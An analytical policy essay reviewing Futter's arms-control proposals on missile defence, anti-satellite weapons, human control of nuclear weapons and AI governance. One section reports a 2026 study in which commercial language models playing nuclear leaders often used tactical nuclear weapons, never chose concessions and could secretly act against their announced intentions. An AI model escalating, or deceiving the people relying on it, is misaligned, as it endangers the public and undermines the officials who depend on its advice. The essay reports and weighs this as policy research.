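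The United States has built land-based versions of its naval Aegis missile defence system, called Aegis Ashore, in Romania and Poland to defend against missiles from Iran. Russia objects because it fears that the interceptors could stop some of its intercontinental missiles. It also suspects that the launchers could fire cruise missiles, since the US Navy uses a closely related launcher for that purpose.

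Futter recommends that European NATO members keep future NATO and US plans in Europe limited to specific threats, coordinate them with Russia if possible, and be open about intentions as well as capabilities. He thinks reviving the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty would be politically difficult, but that limits specific to Europe might be feasible. Cooperation with Russia could begin with sharing data.

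He also concedes that Russia will probably dislike missile defence whatever it can do today, because of what future systems might do. Openness about current interceptors cannot resolve that concern.

Acton and colleagues make a more detailed proposal, in which the United States would let Russia observe one flight test of each of the two interceptor models from a ship near the American test site in Hawaii. Russia would use its own instruments to measure the interceptor's burnout speed, the top speed it reaches when its motors cut off, which helps show which missiles it could catch. The United States would also give notice before first deploying in Europe any new type of interceptor faster than three kilometres per second, and would let Russia measure that interceptor's speed at least sixty days before deployment. This would partly address Russia's fear of future systems.

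The United States would promise never to load offensive missiles into the launchers or modify the launchers to fire them. If the two sides could find visible differences from the naval version that rule out offensive use, satellites or external inspections would be enough to verify this. Otherwise, Russian inspectors could look inside an agreed number of launchers, with the host country's consent.

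Under this package the United States would give up some secrecy and an option it says it does not want. Critics would probably say that revealing burnout speeds endangers national security, but Acton and colleagues reply that the figure would not meaningfully help Russia defeat the interceptors. Russia would give up almost nothing, so Washington would presumably want a concession elsewhere. Futter's version leaves out this bargaining, and "coordinated with Russia" could mean anything from briefing Russia to giving it a veto.

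Russia's invasion of Ukraine has since undercut the idea of "specific threats", which in 2021 mostly meant Iran. European governments now want protection from Russia, and Germany ordered the Israeli Arrow 3 system in 2023 largely for that reason. Coordinating such defences with Russia would make little sense. The Polish Aegis Ashore site became operational in 2024, and in November of that year Russia's foreign ministry said the site was on a list of priority targets. Acton and colleagues had warned that Russia might attack these sites early in a crisis.

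American plans have moved even further from Futter's request. Earlier administrations designed their homeland defences for small attacks from countries such as North Korea and relied on nuclear deterrence against Russia and China. In January 2025 Trump ordered a shield against attacks from any adversary, including "peer" adversaries, with interceptors in orbit and the ability to stop missiles before launch. In May he put the cost of the project, now called Golden Dome, at $175 billion. Russia and China jointly called it deeply destabilising.

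Supporters of Golden Dome can fairly say that Russia and China were expanding or modernising their forces anyway, and that even an imperfect defence might discourage a small strike meant to frighten Washington into backing down. But because the system is meant to defend against all countries, the United States cannot reassure Russia or China that it is aimed at someone else. The Carnegie study proposes a treaty among the three countries to prohibit space-based missile defences, but to sign it the United States would now have to abandon a central part of Golden Dome.

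### Anti-satellite weapons

A satellite's height largely determines how quickly a rocket can reach it. Satellites that photograph the ground in detail, and might help find mobile missiles, mostly fly in low orbit, below 2,000 kilometres. Navigation satellites are much higher. At about 35,800 kilometres, a satellite circles the Earth in 24 hours and so stays above the same region. Many communications satellites orbit at this height, as do infrared satellites that warn of missile launches.

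A direct-ascent weapon climbs from the ground, sea or air straight to its target. In 2007 China destroyed one of its own weather satellites at 850 kilometres, a climb that takes less than ten minutes. The warning satellites orbit about 42 times higher. A rocket on the path that uses the least fuel would take about five hours to reach one, and would need a much more powerful booster. That would give the satellite's owner time to move it, consult allies or telephone the attacker.

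Jamming, lasers and hacking can be used against a satellite without sending a weapon up to its orbit, and a hostile satellite may already be nearby. The separation of satellites by altitude is also weakening, because the United States has begun to put missile-tracking satellites in low orbit, partly to follow hypersonic gliders.

Futter recommends that European institutions continue to build confidence and teach leaders how attacks on satellites could escalate. He says this might include a moratorium on anti-satellite tests and perhaps a ban on deploying direct-ascent weapons. He also raises the possibility of a moratorium on attacking satellites that are central to stability, such as early-warning satellites. Acton and colleagues instead propose that China, Russia and the United States keep their spacecraft out of agreed zones around high-altitude satellites.

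| Measure | Satellites it mainly protects | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium on tests | Those in low orbit, mostly from debris | Wartime use of existing weapons |
| Ban on deploying direct-ascent weapons | Those in low orbit | Lasers, jamming, hacking and attackers already in orbit |
| Moratorium on attacking vital satellites | Early-warning satellites at any height | Most imaging and navigation satellites |
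| Keep-out zones (Acton and colleagues) | High-altitude warning and communications satellites | Low orbit, and interference from a distance |

The moratorium on attacks best fits Futter's focus on pathways to nuclear use, but it is hard to verify, since a state can break it without warning. In a conventional war, a state would have a reason to break it if the enemy's early-warning satellites also helped to intercept missiles. Keep-out zones would be easier to check, because states can track objects in high orbit and would see an intruder approach. However, each state would have to give up inspecting its rivals' satellites up close.

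Missile defence complicates the ban on deployment because, as Futter notes, intercepting a warhead and hitting a low satellite use similar techniques. The United States demonstrated this in 2008, when it destroyed a failing satellite at an altitude of about 250 kilometres with a modified SM-3, from the same family of interceptors it later deployed in Romania and Poland. Washington would refuse a ban that covered those interceptors, and Moscow would call an exemption for them a loophole.

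A test moratorium is easier, since other countries can see the debris from a destructive test, and it has made the most progress of these ideas. Russia destroyed a satellite in November 2021, leaving more than 1,500 trackable fragments. The following April, the United States pledged not to carry out destructive direct-ascent tests. More than thirty-five countries made the same pledge, including every EU member, and in December 2022 the UN General Assembly endorsed the idea with 155 votes. Russia and China voted against it and India abstained, so three of the four countries that have destroyed satellites this way did not support it. The United States gave up little by making the pledge, as it had already shown that its weapon worked.

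In 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing an orbital nuclear weapon to attack satellites, which Russia denied. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty already forbids placing nuclear weapons in orbit. A single nuclear explosion there could disable many countries' satellites, and limits on direct-ascent weapons would not prevent one.

A UN working group on space threats ended in 2023 without an agreed report. The General Assembly later combined two competing successors into one group, with a mandate until 2028. Russia and China want a treaty against placing weapons in space. Western governments prefer rules of behaviour, partly because they doubt that anyone could verify such a treaty and partly because the Russian and Chinese draft would let states keep ground-based anti-satellite missiles. Futter's proposed test moratorium is close to the Western position, but neither side has made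 his proposal to ban the deployment of direct-ascent weapons a main demand.

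## Human control of nuclear weapons, the P5 process and AI governance

In 2021 Futter asked the EU to take the lead in banning autonomous nuclear-armed delivery systems, meaning missiles, torpedoes or aircraft that carry a nuclear weapon and operate without human direction. This was his firmest request, as he qualified the other bans he raised with "perhaps" or "might". He thinks some artificial intelligence (AI) could make nuclear forces safer, so he did not ask governments to keep it out of them altogether.

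### Where Futter sees danger in AI

Futter, drawing on an essay he wrote for the Valdai Discussion Club in October 2020, points out that both superpowers already built partly automated early-warning systems during the Cold War. In 2021 most of the AI in nuclear forces still followed fixed "if-then" rules, which militaries liked because the software was predictable. Newer systems learn from data and could help analysts sort sensor readings. Futter thinks this may be good for stability if it gives leaders earlier and more reliable warning. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, sees similar possibilities in the United States, which is modernising its command systems.

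Learning systems need a lot of data, and nobody has data from a real nuclear attack on a nuclear-armed state. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies the difference between peacetime and crisis data as a key obstacle to safe use. Engineers can train a model on decades of test launches and exercises, but they would still know little about how it would perform in a war.

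Futter worries most about AI that speeds up escalation or exposes a rival's second-strike forces by helping to find submarines and mobile launchers. Someone could also use deepfakes to start or worsen a crisis. None of these uses puts a machine in charge of a nuclear weapon. The software used to find launchers would probably belong to an intelligence agency or a conventional force, so a rule about nuclear command would not cover it.

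In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general who once led the Pentagon's Project Maven, lists many of the same benefits and dangers. He is more pessimistic than Futter and expects the risks of faster decisions and less human involvement to outweigh the gains.

### Too much trust and too little

Governments usually respond to these fears by promising to keep a human "in the loop". The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* quotes a 2012 Pentagon definition of the phrase, which requires a person to select and authorise each specific target. A person "on the loop" can stop the machine but does not have to authorise its actions.

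Futter calls human oversight a "double-edged sword". Some operators trust a machine's output too readily, which psychologists call automation bias. Others distrust the output because they cannot see how the machine produced it, and may ignore a correct warning. Improving the machine does not necessarily solve both problems.

Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is one in a million, and a warning system detects every attack but also gives a false alarm once every 1,000 days. Only about one alarm in 1,000 is then real, and officers who have seen several false ones will be sceptical. Now suppose AI cuts the false alarms to one every 100,000 days, or about 274 years. Ten out of eleven alarms are still false, but probably no officer on duty has ever seen a false one. Officers therefore have good reason to trust the system when it gives an alarm, and they have only a few minutes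 to question it.

In September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly dismissed a satellite warning of American missiles, partly because the system was new and he did not fully trust it. Exercises with planted false alarms might keep later officers equally sceptical, but they would not give anyone more time to decide, so Futter's calls for longer launch times also matter here.

### What a ban would cover

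Futter concedes that his ban would probably need "a very narrow definition" to be technically workable. A nuclear strike involves decisions about whether to launch, what to hit and how to reach the target, and the last of these has long been automated. Some cruise missiles measure the height of the ground beneath them, compare it with a stored map and correct their course. Futter counts this as a basic form of AI. A ban on every nuclear weapon that steers itself would therefore cover a large part of existing arsenals.

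Futter's main example of an autonomous nuclear weapon is Poseidon, also known as Status-6, a nuclear-powered and nuclear-armed Russian torpedo. He treats it as the one exception to nuclear-armed states' reluctance to hand their most safety-critical operations to machines. In October 2025 Vladimir Putin announced that Russia had run it on its reactor for the first time.

As with a cruise missile, Russian leaders would presumably still order a Poseidon launch, and their planners would still choose the port or city. The clearest difference is that Poseidon would travel alone for much longer. A torpedo covering 8,000 kilometres at 100 kilometres per hour would take more than three days, while a cruise missile flying 2,500 kilometres at 900 kilometres per hour arrives in less than three hours. Radio signals barely penetrate deep water, so Moscow might be unable to recall the torpedo if the war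 ended on the second day.

| System | Launch order | Choice of target | Steering | Rule that would forbid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-guiding nuclear cruise missile | People | People | Machine | None |
| Poseidon, on the assumptions above | People | People | Machine, for days | A ban that covers long unsupervised journeys |
| Nuclear-armed drone that waits near possible targets and picks one | People | Machine | Machine | A narrow ban on autonomous delivery systems |
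| Ballistic missiles fired by an automatic retaliation system | Machine | People, in advance | Machine | A pledge that humans decide on nuclear use |

Futter mentions hypothetical nuclear weapons that would loiter near their targets, as Israel's conventional Harpy drone does. His proposed ban would mainly govern what a weapon does after launch, while a pledge of human control governs the launch itself, so a state could keep either promise while breaking the other.

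Futter thought the EU was well placed to lead because some of its members were already pushing to regulate or ban autonomous weapons. But a ban broad enough to include Poseidon would require Russia to scrap a weapon it built to evade American missile defences, just as the United States is planning much larger ones. A narrower ban would cover only weapons that no state is known to have. It would still be useful, because governments give up weapons more easily before they have paid for them, as they did with the 1967 ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. No nuclear-armed state has agreed to either version.

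### Pledges of human control

Governments have done more about the launch decision. In August 2022 Britain, France and the United States told a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) that they would keep "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. Shanahan notes that their paper to the conference does not mention AI. Saltini and Pan (2024) report in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* that Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" when they met in Peru in November 2024.

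By July 2026 the Arms Control Association had listed similar statements from all five nuclear-weapon states that the NPT recognises, and from India and Pakistan, but none from Israel or North Korea. The Trump administration repeated the American commitment in its national report for the 2026 NPT review conference, and France cited the 2022 pledge in its own. Russia reported that human judgement plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces.

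The 2022 paper extends to actions that inform a decision, which arguably include early warning and intelligence analysis, while the Biden-Xi statement covers only the decision. If software wrote the warning report, ranked the options and recommended a strike, an American president who approved the strike would comply with the Biden-Xi statement but perhaps not with the pledge in the 2022 paper.

Russia opposes writing "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define the term. Russia is right that the term is vague. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) also finds, in *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), that states have no shared understanding of human control or of what it means for a human to be in or on the loop.

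The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), adopted as resolution 80/23 on 1 December 2025, addressed the use of AI in nuclear command systems. It demanded human control and oversight until states eliminate nuclear weapons. The vote was 118 in favour and nine against, with 44 abstentions. Britain, France and the United States voted against it, although they had promised much the same thing three years earlier. Russia, Israel and North Korea also voted against it.

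No nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution, according to *Global governance of the AI nuclear nexus* (2026) from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, so China, India and Pakistan must have abstained or been absent. Part of the reason may be that the resolution opens by calling the elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use. These governments may also accept human control as their own policy but refuse to let other states supervise it.

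### How AI could mislead the people in charge

In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that present-day AI could cause a nuclear war through its effects on the people it is supposed to help. It could amplify the blind spots in human thinking, speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis. A human would still give the order, so this could happen even if every government kept its pledge of human control.

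Shanahan describes how this could happen. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command systems, and many conventional networks feed into the wider nuclear enterprise. If an image-recognition model in one of those networks mistook a fuel truck for a missile launcher, the error could pass into an intelligence assessment and then into advice for the president, who might not know that AI had played any part. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning.

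In September 2025 Futter saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. A year later Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), wrote that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries were racing to do so. The two may differ partly over what counts as direct use, but the trend toward using AI in these systems is clear enough. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) calls for fail-safe reviews that take AI into account.

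Simulations at King's College London give some idea of what AI advice might look like. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three commercial models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war.

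News coverage often repeated the figure of 95%, which also appears in King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026). This was the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts or demonstrations, not the share in which anyone used a nuclear weapon. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons or went further in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%.

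Full strategic nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because of a rule that simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a model's choice with a more aggressive one. A critic on the forum LessWrong objects in *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* that these accidents could only escalate a game and occurred only once play had reached the nuclear levels. This is a fair criticism of the totals, but accidents do not explain the many deliberate choices to use tactical weapons.

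Two of Payne's other results matter more for human control. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when they were losing. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. Payne cautions that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

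A game in which models play heads of state is poor evidence that AI would start a war, because governments say they will not give AI that role. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that AI is unlikely to start a nuclear war anytime soon but is making it more likely that people will. Kimball worries that commanders will receive menus of options written by an algorithm. If the algorithm behaved like Payne's models, a president might choose freely from a list that included no compromise options.

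### Threats that a machine would carry out

The pledges also assume that leaders want to keep control. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) explain in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* why some might not. A threat to use nuclear weapons against a nuclear-armed country is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite retaliation. If a computer would carry out the threat automatically, the leader could not back down, which makes the threat more believable.

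They tested this on British members of parliament and the general public. In their scenario, Russia has invaded Estonia and threatens a nuclear attack on NATO countries that come to its aid. Respondents found the threat more credible, and were more willing to back down, when Russia had automated it. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) reports that 800 British citizens took the public survey in September 2023, and about half read about an automated threat. People answering an online survey are not facing an actual attack, and a real government might try to disable the automated system. That would make any promise not to hack nuclear command systems harder to keep.

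The Soviet Union's Dead Hand system, also called Perimeter, is a partial precedent. It would look for signs of a nuclear attack and, if it could not reach the leadership, pass launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a bunker. It was meant to guarantee retaliation, not to support an invasion. Because it kept a human in the loop, it might satisfy a loosely worded pledge.

A pledge of human control could be more useful against threats of automatic launch than against bad advice from software. Nobody outside a government can easily see what software its analysts used, but a state that wants to frighten others with an automatic launch system has to tell them about it, and would then be openly breaking its pledge. This might not stop a leader already willing to invade a NATO country, but states that care about their reputation could lose more by making the threat.

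### The P5 process and unofficial talks

The last of Futter's seven recommendations in 2021 was to keep talking, particularly with Russia and the United States. He wanted official talks to continue alongside Track 1.5 dialogues, which mix officials with outside experts, and Track 2 dialogues, which involve only non-officials. The EU would host meetings and support efforts to build trust. Unofficial participants can discuss awkward questions, such as how much of a warning report may be written by software, without committing their governments to an answer.

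The obvious official forum for discussing human control is the P5 process, the regular talks begun in 2009 among the five nuclear-weapon states under the NPT (China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States). Futter's 2021 paper does not mention the process, but it would suit some of his proposals. The five states published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2015 and could define human control in the same way. In 2024 Paul Dean, a US State Department official, said that a Chinese and Russian commitment to human control would be "very welcome in a P5 context", according to TechSpot's *US seeks assurance from China and Russia*.

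China and Russia have since made statements of their own, but the five have not turned them into a common policy. In July 2026, after the NPT review conference, the Arms Control Association wrote that the major nuclear-armed states were not actively discussing how to apply or enforce the principle. Kimball suggests they hold technical talks on automatic "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that lead to nuclear escalation.

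The format also leaves out India, one of the four powers whose restraint Futter called for in 2022. Admitting India would be awkward, because it never joined the NPT and the other members would seem to be recognising it as a nuclear-weapon state. A separate declaration avoids this problem. Chatham House proposes extending the Biden-Xi statement to all nine nuclear-armed states, or asking their leaders for individual statements if a joint one is too difficult. Seven of the nine have now made individual statements, so another round would add little. It would be more useful for states to agree on what the wording means, and India and Pakistan could take part in that without joining the P5.

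### Nuclear weapons in wider AI governance

International rules on AI mostly do not address nuclear weapons. In February 2023 the United States proposed a declaration on military AI that called for human control over nuclear use, as the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* reported. The final version dropped that line and, as Shanahan points out, does not mention nuclear weapons. The "Blueprint for Action" from a 2024 summit in South Korea on military AI does include the principle of human control over nuclear use. Britain, France, the United States and Pakistan endorsed the blueprint, but it is not binding.

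The General Assembly passed its first resolution on military AI in December 2024, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that in November 2025 one of the Assembly's committees approved a second general text by 166 votes to five and, on the same day, the one on AI in nuclear command by only 115 to eight, with 44 abstentions. Many governments that are willing to discuss military AI are evidently more cautious about nuclear command. A UN draft on AI governance that another committee approved in November 2026 covers only non-military uses, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

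Talks on autonomous weapons come closest to Futter's proposed ban. The General Assembly called for informal consultations in New York in 2025 to help slow-moving negotiations on a treaty or other agreement (Klare, *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*, 2024). A treaty against weapons that choose their own targets could in principle cover a nuclear-armed drone. But these talks deal mainly with conventional weapons, and SIPRI's *Advancing governance at the nexus* (2025) finds that work on nuclear AI has centred on keeping a human in the loop of command systems. Neither effort focuses on what Futter wants to ban, which may be one reason his proposal has made so little progress.

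Futter also wanted experts to brief policymakers on AI and to involve private companies, because they make many of the most important advances. This has begun on a small scale. In July 2026 Jason Pruet of OpenAI joined Kimball and two Nobel laureates on a panel about AI in nuclear weapon systems, and an appeal from Rome that month called for governments to work with developers on the problem. Companies know how their models fail and could test whether the models give more aggressive advice under a deadline. But companies also sell to armed forces, so governments would need their own staff who can check what the companies tell them.
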